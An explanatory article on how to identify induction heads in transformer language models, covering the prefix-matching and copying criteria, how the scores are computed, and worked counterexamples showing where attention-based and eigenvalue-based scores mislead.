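# Prefix matching and copying: how to tell whether an attention head is an induction head

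## What are the two parts of an induction head?

An induction head is a component of a transformer language model that continues repeated sequences. If token A was followed by token B earlier in a text and A appears again, the head attends back to that B and raises the probability that the model produces B next. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues found these heads in a very small model and named them in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). A few months later, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues followed them through the training of 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, by which they meant the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text. Their evidence is causal in small models and mostly correlational in large ones.

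The description of an induction head covers where the head attends and how its output affects the prediction. A head can fit the first part of this description but not the second, which causes most of the difficulty in deciding what counts as an induction head.

### The machinery

A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each token's position it keeps a vector called the residual stream. This vector starts as an encoding of the token, and every layer adds to it. Some additions come from MLP layers, which work on one position at a time, and the rest come from attention heads, the only components that carry information between positions. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities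 for the next token.

An attention head working at position i gives a weight aᵢⱼ to each position j up to and including i. The weights add up to 1, and to say that a head "attends to" a token means that the token's position gets a large weight. The head then adds a weighted sum to the residual stream at i. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the sum is

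head output at i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ W_OV

Here xⱼ is the residual stream at position j when it reaches the head, and W_OV is the product of the head's value and output weights. This product, called the OV circuit, determines what the head writes.

The attention weights aᵢⱼ come from the head's other half, the QK circuit, which consists of the query and key matrices and doesn't use W_OV. Position i supplies a query, each available position j supplies a key, and the head scores each pair as xᵢ W_QK xⱼᵀ. It then rescales the scores by a constant and applies a softmax to get the weights.

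### From A B … A to B

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces an example in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". Here A is "Aunt" and B is "Sally".

No head in the first layer of an ordinary transformer can do this by induction. The score between the second "Aunt" and "Sally" depends only on the residual streams at those two positions, and at the start nothing in the stream at "Sally" records which token came before it. An earlier head has to put that information there. In its simplest form the whole process runs like this:

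1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it. At "Sally" it attends to "Aunt" and adds a coded copy of "Aunt" to the residual stream.
2. In a later layer the induction head, working at the second "Aunt", forms its query from the token at that position.
3. The induction head forms its keys from what the previous-token head wrote. The key at "Sally" therefore encodes the fact that "Aunt" came just before. It matches the query, and attention lands on "Sally".
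4. The OV circuit takes the identity of the token at that position, "Sally", and writes it into the stream at the second "Aunt", in a form that the unembedding turns into a higher logit for "Sally".

The coded copy in the first step keeps "this token" distinct from "the token before". If the previous-token head added A's embedding unchanged, a B preceded by A would look exactly like an A preceded by B, since a sum has no order. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) writes the mechanism in symbols. The residual stream at B's position holds B's own embedding, w_E(b), plus a remapped version of A's, w₁(a) = W_O W_V w_E(a), where W_O and W_V are the previous-token head's matrices. The induction head matches w_E(a) at the second A against w₁(a) at B, and outputs w_U(b), the vector that represents B at the unembedding. Trained models do something close to this. In a comment published with the 2022 paper,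 Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described two-layer models in which the previous-token head copies token information into a new subspace of the residual stream and the induction head's QK matrix maps it back.

The two circuits of an induction head use different information from the same position. The QK circuit uses the record of what came before B, and the OV circuit uses B itself. Olsson and colleagues note that the identity of the attended token strongly affects the output but has little effect on the attention pattern.

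"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tested the role of the shifted key by building it into the architecture. In its "smeared key" models, each position's key is a trainable mixture of its own key and the previous position's key, so a head no longer needs help from an earlier layer. Ordinary one-layer models never form induction heads and gain little from a long context. With smeared keys, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier in training. This is decent evidence, at least in small models, that ordinary one-layer models had lacked access to the preceding token.

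Real induction heads don't follow the four steps exactly. Scherlis replaced an induction head's attention scores with a simple rule (attend to exact matches and to the first token of the text) and recovered about 65% of the loss difference that removing the head produced. Extending the rule to match two-token prefixes as well recovered another 10%. The same test on the previous-token head recovered 99%, so the first step is a nearly complete description, but the third is clearly a simplification. After Elhage and colleagues corrected a software bug, it turned out that two of the induction heads in their model also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

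Induction heads can also work in other ways. In GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a version in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and retrieves its position. The induction head then uses that position, shifted forward by one, in its query. According to the walkthrough *Induction heads illustrated*, heads of this kind seem to form less easily. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) reports another variant in masked diffusion language models, which fill in blanked-out positions instead of writing from left to right. The position to be filled contains only a mask, so there is no visible token to build a query from, and an earlier head has to help construct the query as well as the key.

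In the usual left-to-right case, attention ends up on the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, whichever route the model takes. In the sequence A B … A, that token is B. We call it the induction target.

### Why the halves come apart

Elhage and colleagues justify treating the two circuits separately with a thought experiment. Run a model once and record every head's attention pattern. Then run it again with those patterns held fixed. In the second run each head's output is a linear function of the vectors it draws on, because the weights aᵢⱼ are now constants. In a model made only of attention layers, the logits as a whole become a linear function of the input tokens. (Layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each layer, complicates this. Elhage and colleagues fold it into the neighbouring weights, up to a scaling factor that varies.)

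Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on the induction target B and the remaining 0.1 on the first token of the text, which adds nothing to the head's output. Suppose also that with full attention on B, the head's OV circuit would add 5 to B's logit through the unembedding. The head then adds 4.5. If we reverse the sign of W_OV, the head subtracts 4.5 instead, and if we set W_OV to zero, it contributes nothing. The attention pattern on this text is identical in all three cases, so a plot of it would look like an induction head each time.

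The 0.1 attention weight on the first token reflects how real induction heads behave. When there is no earlier copy of the current token, the induction heads in the two-layer model attend to the start of the text. The value vector there is small, so they move almost no information. This is why Elhage and colleagues often plotted attention multiplied by the size of the value vector. That product measures how much a head moves from a position, but not whether the result favours B.

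Trained models also contain heads that copy without matching prefixes. Most of the heads in Elhage and colleagues' one-layer models copy, meaning that their OV circuits raise the logit of whatever token they attend to. But a one-layer model cannot match prefixes in the way just described, and these heads instead attend to tokens that could plausibly come next. A test for copying alone would therefore misidentify many heads as induction heads.

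The matching half can also change while the copying half stays the same. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that follows rhyme. At the word "gleam" at the end of a line of verse, it attends to the line break that came after "dream". Its QK circuit matches a vowel sound, where an ordinary induction head would match a token. Its OV circuit still copies the line break it attends to by promoting another line break.

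In practice, the two halves take their input from the same residual stream, and training shapes them together, since a head that finds the induction target is more useful if it then does something with it. But the mathematics doesn't allow us to infer one half from the other.

### The definition on repeated random tokens

In the two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues could identify induction heads from the weights. That gets much harder once a model has MLP layers and dozens of attention layers, and Olsson and colleagues admitted that the earlier paper had been vague about what exactly made a head an induction head. They settled on a definition by behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must show two properties:

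- **Prefix matching.** The head "attends to the token which induction would suggest comes next", as Olsson and colleagues put it. This is the induction target.
- **Copying.** The head's output increases the logit of the token it attends to.

An induction head must do both prefix matching and copying. A head that attends to the induction target but does not raise that token's logit is not an induction head. In practice, heads show the two properties to varying degrees, and the paper reports a continuum of scores with a distinct group of heads far above chance.

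The random tokens rule out other explanations. In ordinary text, a head might attend to "Sally" after "Aunt" because names tend to follow "Aunt", regardless of what came earlier in the passage. The copying heads of one-layer models work roughly this way. When the tokens are random, knowledge of English doesn't help, and B is a good guess after A only because B followed A last time. Elhage and colleagues had already tested their heads on a random sequence repeated three times, which they called probably the hardest test, and the heads still attended to the right tokens.

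In ordinary text, a head can attend to a token because of its meaning as well as because of a prefix match. Kamath and colleagues found that heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku attended to "Sally" in large part because they favoured names, especially names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" signal at "Sally", only in the QK circuits of those heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and offered generic aunt names. On a longer prompt with "Aunt Mary Sue", the heads combined this preference with a true prefix match, in which "Mary" in the query matched "the token after Mary" in the key. A random sequence removes the influence of meaning and leaves only the prefix match.

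The term "induction head" therefore has two definitions. Elhage and colleagues defined the head by its mechanism in a two-layer model, and Olsson and colleagues defined it by its behaviour on random tokens. Variengien's post *Some common confusion about induction heads* warns that passing the behavioural test does not show that a head deep inside a large model uses the two-head mechanism, or that induction is its main function on ordinary text.

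Even the behavioural definition requires two measurements, prefix matching and copying, but researchers often make only one. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) accepts that identifying an induction head should in principle mean showing both, but selects heads by prefix matching alone, as a proxy. There is some evidence that this shortcut loses information. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) searched for the training examples that help induction heads form, using one probe that covered the whole head and another that covered only its attention. The attention-only probe did worse.

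## What does the prefix-matching score measure, and what can it not show?

The prefix-matching score, which many papers call the induction score, is the average attention that a head gives to the induction target on repeated random tokens. It takes little compute, because a single run on one such sequence gives the attention patterns of every head. But the score only measures where a head attends, so a high score cannot show what the head writes.

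### The formula and the protocol

As before, aᵢⱼ is the attention from position i to position j. If the token at position i has appeared before, let T(i) be the set of positions directly after its earlier appearances, and let Q be the set of all positions i of this kind. Then

prefix-matching score = (1 / |Q|) Σ_{i ∈ Q} Σ_{j ∈ T(i)} aᵢⱼ

A head that never attends to an induction target scores 0, and a head that attends to nothing else scores 1.

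Olsson and colleagues drew 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common ones, wrote the block four times in a row, and put a start-of-sequence token in front, for a total of 101 tokens. They averaged the score over ten such sequences. They report that without the start token, some heads that match prefixes in real text get anomalously low scores. A likely reason is that induction heads attend to the first token when there is no match, and an ordinary random token may not work for this purpose.

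With four copies of the block, a token in the last copy has three targets. The paper's methods section describes the score as the average of all the attention entries that lead from a token to its targets. The 75 tokens in the second, third and fourth copies have 25 × (1 + 2 + 3) = 150 such entries, and each token's attention sums to 1, so no head could score above 75/150 = 0.5. Yet the paper lists heads with scores of 0.75, 0.85 and 0.94. The published scores must come from a different average, presumably one that adds up the attention to a token's targets first, as the formula above does. This is consistent with the paper's description elsewhere of the score as the average fraction of a head's attention that goes to the expected token.

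Later work computes the score differently. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, scored the heads of 12 models on blocks of 50 random tokens shown twice, and averaged over 1,000 sequences. With only two copies, each token has a single target, so they add up the attention from the i-th token of the second copy to the (i+1)-th token of the first, then normalise. Luger and colleagues compute the same quantity on a standard dataset instead of random tokens. Their score is closer to what a head does in practice, but it can again be affected by the tokens' meaning, which the random tokens were used to prevent.

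### Six tokens by hand

Take a block of three tokens, K M T, and show it twice: K M T K M T. The start token is left out to keep the table small. The first three positions have no earlier copy to match, so only the last three count. Suppose a head attends from them like this, with the induction target in bold:

| Attending from | K (1) | M (2) | T (3) | K (4) | M (5) | T (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
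| K (4) | 0.10 | **0.80** | 0.05 | 0.05 | – | – |
| M (5) | 0.15 | 0.05 | **0.70** | 0.05 | 0.05 | – |
| T (6) | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.60** | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The target for each repeated token is the token that followed its first occurrence. The target is M at position 2 for the second K, T at position 3 for the second M, and K at position 4 for the second T. The score is (0.80 + 0.70 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.70.

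Another program can give the same attention pattern a quite different score. TransformerLens, a software library for inspecting a transformer's activations, includes a ready-made detector for induction heads (*Coverage for transformer_lens/head_detector.py*, 2026). By default, the detector divides the attention on targets by all the attention in the pattern, including the rows for the first copy, which have no targets. Each of the six rows adds up to 1, so our head gets 2.1 / 6 = 0.35, while a flawless head would get 0.5. A score of 0.4 is therefore close to perfect under this convention but middling under the other.

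This does no harm when a researcher only ranks the heads of one model, since the total is the same for every head. It matters for fixed thresholds, and for comparisons between papers. An option that ignores attention to the start token is riskier, because it takes that attention out of the total as well. Consider a head that leaves 98% of its attention on the start token, puts the other 2% on the target, and attends to nothing else. With the option on, this nearly idle head gets a perfect 1. (There is also a trap in the code: if the user passes a list of texts and asks for a head type by name, the detector drops this option and the others and goes back to the defaults.)

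### Why attention cannot reveal the output

The formula uses only the attention weights and the positions of the targets. The researcher fixes the positions by choosing the tokens, and the QK circuit computes the attention weights from the residual stream as it enters the head's layer. The head's OV matrix, W_OV, affects neither, because the head adds its output to the stream only after computing its attention weights, and that output can affect only later parts of the model. Replacing W_OV with any other matrix would therefore leave the head's score unchanged on every sequence.

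Changing what an early head writes can change the scores of later heads, because they read the altered stream. For example, silencing a previous-token head could ruin the score of the induction head that depends on it. But a head's output can't affect its own score this way. It can't affect it through generated text either, because the test uses a fixed sequence.

Here are exact weights for the earlier example of one attention pattern with three different outputs. Suppose three heads each put 0.7 of their attention on the target B, and their OV matrices are +2, 0 and −2 times the identity matrix. Suppose also that the token embeddings are orthonormal (each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others) and that the unembedding uses the same vectors. Assume that the residual stream at B's position holds only B's embedding, e_B, and that the heads write nothing from the positions that get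 the other 0.3. A head whose OV matrix is c times the identity then writes 0.7c × e_B, which directly adds 0.7c to B's logit and leaves the other logits unchanged.

The first head raises B's logit by 1.4, which multiplies the odds of B against any other token by about four. The second doesn't change B's logit. The third lowers it by 1.4, which cuts the odds to about a quarter of what they were. All three have a prefix-matching score of 0.7, but only the first is an induction head.

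Averaging the score over 1,000 sequences instead of ten makes it less noisy, but it still measures only the attention pattern. The alternative measure in TransformerLens, which compares the whole pattern with an ideal one entry by entry, has the same limit.

A high score can still be evidence of copying in a trained model. Olsson and colleagues found that heads with high prefix-matching scores were more likely than others to copy. But this correlation is a product of training, and researchers have to measure how strong it is in each model.

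### How the attention got there

The score also doesn't show what causes the attention, because many different computations in the QK circuit can produce the same weights. Heads with the same score of 0.7 may match one token or a run of several, and they may find the target through a previous-token head or by some other mechanism.

A head could in principle score well without matching any tokens. In the protocol with blocks of 25, the nearest target is always 24 positions back, so a head that always attended 24 positions back, whatever the tokens were, would get a perfect score. Real heads probably don't get their scores this way, because ordinary text gives a model no obvious reason to learn that distance. Varying the block length would be an easy way to rule it out.

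Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. They generated 10,000 random sequences of 128 tokens, each opening with a start token. In each sequence, they placed an A followed immediately by a B at a random position in the first half, and a second A at a random position in the second half. The distance from the second A to the target therefore varies between sequences, so a head that always attends a fixed distance back would rarely land on the target.

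Olsson and colleagues used the weights of their small attention-only models to check what caused the attention. For each head, they measured how strongly its QK circuit favours keys in which "the token before" equals the current token. They combined the contributions of all earlier heads, weighting each by how much it attends to the previous token, and took the trace (the sum of the eigenvalues) of the resulting matrix. The trace correlated well with the prefix-matching score, so in those models the score tracks the textbook mechanism. This check does not cover other mechanisms or larger models.

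A low score does not always rule out an induction head. Luger and colleagues point out that their score compares tokens literally, so it misses heads that match on something looser, such as a rhyme or a translation. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, induction heads in the early layers often copy literally, while looser matching appears in the middle layers, so a search by score is biased towards heads in the early layers.

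The discussion under *Some common confusion about induction heads* includes a related observation. Its author and colleagues replaced the distant context in a single head's input with unrelated text and recorded how much worse the model's predictions became. In the small version of GPT-2, some heads depended heavily on context by this test but scored low on the tests for induction. The author couldn't say whether those heads do something like induction on natural text or something else. A low score is good evidence that a head doesn't match literal prefixes on random tokens, but weak evidence about what the head does with English.

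### Which token is the target?

All of this assumes that everyone scores attention to the same token, but the literature is muddled on this point, starting with the paper that introduced the score.

In the sequence X A B … A, where the last A is the current token, an induction head should attend to B, which was preceded by A. Olsson and colleagues originally defined prefix matching as attention to tokens that were preceded by the current token. In September 2022 they published a correction that called this wording wrong, and in the current definition the head attends to tokens that "were followed by" the current token. In this sequence, that token is X. But in the next sentence of the definition, the head still attends to the token that induction would suggest comes next, which is B. The two sentences contradict each other, and the original wording was correct. It remains in the introduction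 of the paper's web version, where the induction head finds "tokens preceded by the present token".

If the first sentence of the reworded definition is read literally, a plain previous-token head would also satisfy it, because the token immediately before the current one was followed by the current one.

The slip seems to be only in the wording. The heads in the paper continue repeated random sequences, which a head that attended to X and copied it could not do, because it would promote X. Tom Lieberum of the University of Amsterdam, whose replication appears alongside the paper, restated the criterion with B as the token the head attends to.

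The wording has spread anyway. Demidov and Goswami (2024), in *Induction*, a chapter for a university course, repeat that the head attends to tokens "that were followed by the current one", although their own example is correct: after "cat sat", a second "cat" leads to "sat". "Some common confusion about induction heads", a post written to clarify the definitions, describes prefix matching as attention to the first A. A commenter pointed out an A that should have been a B, and the author fixed it, but the description of the score still has A.

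Hoogland and colleagues also describe the prefix-matching score as the attention from the second A back to the first A, and in their case this is the stated method of measurement. They attribute the definition to Olsson and colleagues.

The choice of offset decides what kind of head the score finds. Here are the three versions applied to the attention pattern from the six-token example:

| Token that the score looks at | In X A B … A | Score in the example | Kind of head with a high score |
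|---|---|---|---|
| The one after the earlier copy | B | 0.70 | Prefix-matching head |
| The earlier copy itself | A | 0.07 | Duplicate-token head |
| The one before the earlier copy | X | 0.10 | A head that looks one step too far back |

(The last score averages over two positions instead of three, since nothing comes before the first K.)

A duplicate-token head attends from a token to earlier copies of the same token. This is a recognised type with its own name in the TransformerLens detector. The library builds its induction pattern by taking the duplicate-token pattern, which marks every earlier copy of the current token, and shifting all the marks one place to the right. The detector has no named type for the third row.

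So if Hoogland and colleagues measured what they describe, a perfect induction head would have scored 0 and a duplicate-token head would have scored 1. They probably measured something else. When they tracked the score through the training of a two-layer, attention-only model, it rose for two heads in the second layer. Those heads read from the output of the model's previous-token heads, and the model got better at in-context learning over the same period. Real induction heads behave this way, so the error may be in the description and not in the code. The paper's text alone isn't enough to tell. Anyone who reuses a published score can check by running the code on a toy sequence such as K M T K M T and looking at which entries it adds up.

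### How the score became the label

Olsson and colleagues built separate tests for the two properties in their definition of an induction head, prefix matching and copying. They reported both scores for the individual heads they presented as examples. They also did not call a head an induction head if it matches prefixes but lowers the logit of the token it attends to.

The paper's training plots are less strict, because they score each head on prefix matching alone. They are the basis for its central observation, that induction heads form abruptly, early in training, just as in-context learning improves. The plots of which layers contain induction heads also use only this score. Strictly speaking, these figures show when and where prefix-matching heads form. For the small models, experiments that remove one head at a time support the stronger claim about induction heads, since in-context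 learning drops when high-scoring heads are removed. There are no such experiments for the large models.

To count as an induction head in Lieberum's replication, a head had to attend to B, and B's logit had to go up. But *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a write-up of experiments at Redwood Research, defines induction heads by attention alone, as heads that attend from A back to the B that followed an earlier A. The researchers identified them by looking at the second layer's attention patterns on text with opportunities for induction.

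Software tools then adopted the shortcut of identifying induction heads from their attention patterns. When a user requests "induction_head", the TransformerLens detector returns one number per head, which it computes from the attention pattern without examining the value or output weights. It also accepts any text, so users can skip the random tokens that keep meaning from influencing the score. The *Attention Visualization Guide* for mlxterp, a smaller library, describes a similar feature that automatically identifies head types, including induction heads, from attention patterns.

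Teaching material also uses prefix matching to find induction heads. Students look for these heads in an exercise from ARENA, a training programme for people entering technical AI safety. *Opening the box*, an unofficial companion to the course by arena-in-12-weeks, says the exercise scores heads by averaging one diagonal of the attention pattern. When the block length is fixed, the targets are all the same distance back, so they form a diagonal stripe on a plot. The companion warns that the head's output needs a separate test, and its glossary defines an induction head by what it copies, which the diagonal can't show. Demidov and Goswami list both prefix matching and copying as properties of induction heads, but explicitly invite the reader to assume that an induction head is a prefix-matching head, and they interpret the training plots on that assumption.

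Convenience probably explains much of this. The attention score runs from 0 to 1, can be computed without deciding how to interpret a head's output, and matches what a researcher sees in a plot of the attention pattern. Luger and colleagues also use it, but they call it a proxy.

Yin and Steinhardt label the top 2% of a model's heads by this score as induction heads. That is about 20 heads in a model with 1,024, and about three in the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 144. A relative cutoff always selects some heads, even in a model that has no induction heads. It also doesn't separate heads that copy the target from heads that suppress it. Their conclusion that induction heads matter little for learning a task from a few examples in the prompt is therefore, strictly, about prefix-matching heads.

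## How do a head's weights show that it copies?

The prefix-matching score doesn't test copying, the other half of the definition. A researcher can test it without running the model on any text, by multiplying together the weights that connect an attended token to the logits and checking whether tokens raise their own logits.

### The full OV circuit

Suppose a head puts all its attention on one position, and the residual stream there holds only the embedding of one token. Four matrices then act in turn. The embedding W_E supplies the token's vector, W_V compresses it into the head's small internal space, W_O expands the result back to the width of the residual stream, and the unembedding W_U turns it into logits. The product is the full OV circuit:

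M = W_U W_O W_V W_E

(This notation uses column vectors, so the first matrix to act stands on the right. The earlier formula for a head's output used row vectors and ran the other way.)

M is a table with a column for every token the head could attend to and a row for every logit. The entry in row i and column j is the amount that an attention weight of 1 on token j adds to the logit of token i. A weight of 0.7 adds 0.7 times as much. The diagonal holds each token's effect on its own logit, so in a copying head the diagonal entries should be large compared with the other entries in their columns.

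GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so each head's table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues searched similar tables for their largest entries and found a lot of copying, some of it off the diagonal. For example, their tokeniser stores " Ralph", with a leading space, as one token, but splits "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph". This is still copying in the ordinary sense, although the head raises a different token from the one it attends to.

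### What a positive eigenvalue means

To summarise such a table in one number, Elhage and colleagues turned to its eigenvalues. An eigenvector of M is a weighted combination of tokens, v, that M maps to a multiple of itself:

Mv = λv

The multiple λ is the eigenvalue. As input, v describes a combination of tokens the head attends to, and as output, it describes logits. If λ is a positive real number, attending to that combination of tokens raises the logits for the same combination.

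Suppose a head can attend to two tokens, "dog" with and without a leading space, and attending to either one raises its own logit by 2 and the other's by 1. If the head splits its attention equally between them, each logit rises by 1.5. The output is three times the input, so (½, ½) is an eigenvector with λ = 3. The other eigenvector is (1, −1), with λ = 1, because moving all the attention from the second token to the first raises the first logit by 1 and lowers the second by 1. Elhage and colleagues expect most eigenvectors in real models to contrast sets of tokens in this way, such as singular and plural words. Attending to tokens in one set then raises that set's logits and lowers the other's.

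When λ is negative, the combination lowers itself. Eigenvalues can also be complex, in pairs a ± bi, which happens when M turns some combinations of tokens into different ones instead of only stretching them. The eigenvalue copying score puts all of this on one scale:

score = Σλ / Σ|λ|

The imaginary parts of each pair cancel in the numerator but still count towards |λ| in the denominator, so rotation moves the score towards 0. The score reaches 1 only if every nonzero eigenvalue is real and positive, and −1 only if every one is real and negative. A random matrix should have about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, and many complex ones, so its score should be near 0. Elhage and colleagues saw roughly this pattern in their OV circuits before training.

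The score weights eigenvalues by size rather than counting them. Eigenvalues of 10, −1, −1 and −1 give 7/13, or 0.54, even though three of the four are negative. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) calls the same formula the "fraction of positive eigenvalues" but reports a value of −0.65 for one QK circuit, and such a fraction can't be negative.

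### From 50,257 × 50,257 to 64 × 64

Almost all of M's eigenvalues are zero, because everything the head moves has to pass through its internal space. In GPT-2 small this space has d_head = 64 dimensions. Group the product at that bottleneck:

M = AB, where A = W_U W_O (50,257 × 64) and B = W_V W_E (64 × 50,257)

Multiplying in the opposite order gives BA, which is only 64 × 64 and has the same nonzero eigenvalues. To see why, suppose ABv = λv with λ ≠ 0, and let w = Bv. This w can't be zero, because then ABv would be zero too. Now

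BAw = B(ABv) = B(λv) = λw

so λ is also an eigenvalue of BA. The same argument with A and B exchanged works in the other direction, and repeated eigenvalues appear equally often in both products. M's other eigenvalues, at least 50,193 of them, are zero and add nothing to either sum in the score.

A head with a one-dimensional internal space shows the saving. Let A be the column (2, 1) and B the row (1, 3). Then AB has rows (2, 6) and (1, 3), with eigenvalues 5 and 0, while BA is the single number 1 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 5. A demonstration notebook for TransformerLens uses the shortcut to score every head in GPT-2 small in a few seconds. (The notebook also calls the score formula "a bit of a hack", but one that seems to work well in practice.)

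The swap preserves the eigenvalues and the trace, but not the Frobenius norm, which measures the overall size of a matrix as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the example, the norm is about 7.1 for AB and 5 for BA. Elhage and colleagues later corrected a bug in their library, which had applied the swap to a norm. The bug affected their diagram of connections between heads but not their copying scores.

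*ReDeEP* (2024), a method for detecting hallucinations in models that answer from retrieved documents, does not use the shortcut. It rejects the eigenvalue score as requiring too much computation for large models, and instead estimates the balance of positive and negative eigenvalues from the trace of M and from Gershgorin discs, regions of the complex plane that must contain the eigenvalues. But the radius of each disc is a sum over a whole row of M, so computing the discs directly means going through billions of entries, while the shortcut needs only the eigenvalues of a 64 × 64 or 128 × 128 matrix. The final ranking also uses the absolute value of the trace. As described, this would let a head that strongly suppresses the tokens it attends to rank as a copying head.

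### Small tables, and where the score misleads

Suppose attending to each of three tokens raises only that token's logit, by 3, 2 and 1. M is then diag(3, 2, 1), its eigenvalues are the diagonal entries, and the score is 6/6 = 1. If every sign is reversed, the head suppresses whichever token it attends to, and the score is −6/6 = −1. The score doesn't depend on how strongly the head copies, so dividing the original M by 1,000 still gives a score of 1, though the head would hardly affect the output.

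Now suppose attending to token 1 raises token 2, attending to token 2 raises token 3, and attending to token 3 raises token 1, each by 1. The eigenvalues of this cyclic shift are 1 and −0.5 ± 0.87i. They add up to 0 and their absolute values add up to 3, so the score is 0/3 = 0. This score is correct for copying, since no token raises itself. But a random matrix would also score about 0, so the score can't distinguish this head's exact rule from randomness.

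A score of 1 can be wrong about copying altogether. Consider this table:

| Change in the logit of | Attending to token 1 | Attending to token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Token 2 | 0 | 1 |

Both eigenvalues are 1, so the score is 1. But attending to token 2 adds 5 to the logit of token 1 and 1 to the logit of token 2, which cuts the odds of token 2 against token 1 by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. The eigenvalues of a triangular matrix are its diagonal entries, so the off-diagonal 5 doesn't affect the score.

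Elhage and colleagues warn that a token can lower its own logit even when the table has a perfect score. The table with rows (4, 3) and (−2, −1) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, but attending to token 2 raises token 1 by 3 and lowers token 2 by 1. This happens because the eigenvectors (1, −1) and (3, −2) are far from perpendicular. Token 2 is (0, 1), which equals (3, −2) − 3(1, −1). M doubles (3, −2) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so the result is 2(3, −2) − 3(1, −1) = (3, −1).

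A positive score guarantees only that the diagonal entries are positive on average, because the eigenvalues add up to the trace, which is the sum of the diagonal. Elhage and colleagues describe this as "copying on average". The average gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so a token that almost never appears in text counts as much as a comma. The copying score doesn't correct for this. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) deals with a similar problem when it compares the OV matrices of different heads, by giving less weight to directions along which real data hardly vary.

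The score can also mislead because softmax ignores a constant added to every logit. If all nine entries of a three-token table are 1, the eigenvalues are 3, 0 and 0, and the score is again 1. But every attended token then raises all three logits by the same amount, which changes no probability. Subtracting the mean from each column before computing the eigenvalues fixes this, because the all-ones table becomes zero and gets no score. The same correction moves the score of the table with the 5 in it from 1 to −1. This is fairer, since attending to token 2 lowers its logit by 4 relative to the other token's, while attending to token 1 raises its relative logit by only 1. The correction doesn't help with the table whose rows are (4, 3) and (−2, −1), which still scores 1.

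These tables are deliberate counterexamples, and nothing here suggests that trained heads often look like them. But they show that a high score doesn't prove that a head copies.

### Copying heads in one- and two-layer models

Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer, attention-only model were significantly copying by this score. They got the same impression from reading the expanded weights. These 10 heads are the ones mentioned earlier that copy without matching prefixes.

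"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" gave each head in its two-layer model two scores. The first was the copying score of the head's OV circuit. The second applied the same formula to the part of the QK circuit in which an earlier head has shifted the keys by one token. Positive eigenvalues in that part mean that the head matches the current token to positions where the previous token is identical to it. All the induction heads were near the top on both scores.

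Elhage and colleagues consider whether this is circular, because they first noticed these heads through their strong connection to a first-layer head. But they measured that connection with a norm, which has no sign, so a strong connection did not require the matching eigenvalues to be positive. It also had no bearing on the OV circuits. This reasoning seems right, although the result comes from a single small model.

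"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" treats positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying, because they are improbable by default and agree with manual inspection, but it doesn't settle what should count as a copying matrix. For example, it reports that slightly larger models often have heads that pick up some mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms. These heads copy information about a token but not the token itself.

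Negative eigenvalues can mean different things. In *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024), the OV circuits of all the second-layer heads look like a negative identity matrix, and the eigenvalue score confirms that these heads write the negative of what they attend to. But Elhage and colleagues saw some heads with large negative eigenvalues in W_O W_V that attend mainly to the current token. They suspect that these heads delete information from the residual stream to make room for new information. Such deletion need not involve suppressing a prediction.

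### The diagonal and the top output

A more direct approach is to look at the diagonal of M. Elhage and colleagues report that its entries tend strongly to be positive in their copying heads. The average diagonal entry also reflects the head's strength, which the eigenvalue score ignores. But it depends on the lengths of the token vectors, and it doesn't compare a token's effect on its own logit with its effect on other tokens' logits.

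The top-output test makes that comparison. For each column, it checks whether the largest entry is on the diagonal, and the result is the share of tokens that pass. Here are the three measures on the small tables:

| Table | Eigenvalue score | Average diagonal entry | Tokens that are their own top output |
|---|---|---|---|
| diag(3, 2, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Its negative | −1 | −2 | 0 of 3 |
| Cyclic shift | 0 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
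| Rows (1, 5) and (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Rows (4, 3) and (−2, −1) | 1 | 1.5 | 1 of 2 |
| All ones, three tokens | 1 | 1 | Three-way ties |

Only the top-output test flags all three misleading tables. However, it doesn't measure how strongly a head copies, and requiring each token to be its own top output is too strict for real vocabularies, where a head attending to "dog" may raise "Dog" slightly more than "dog". Researchers therefore usually check whether the token is among its own top five or ten outputs.

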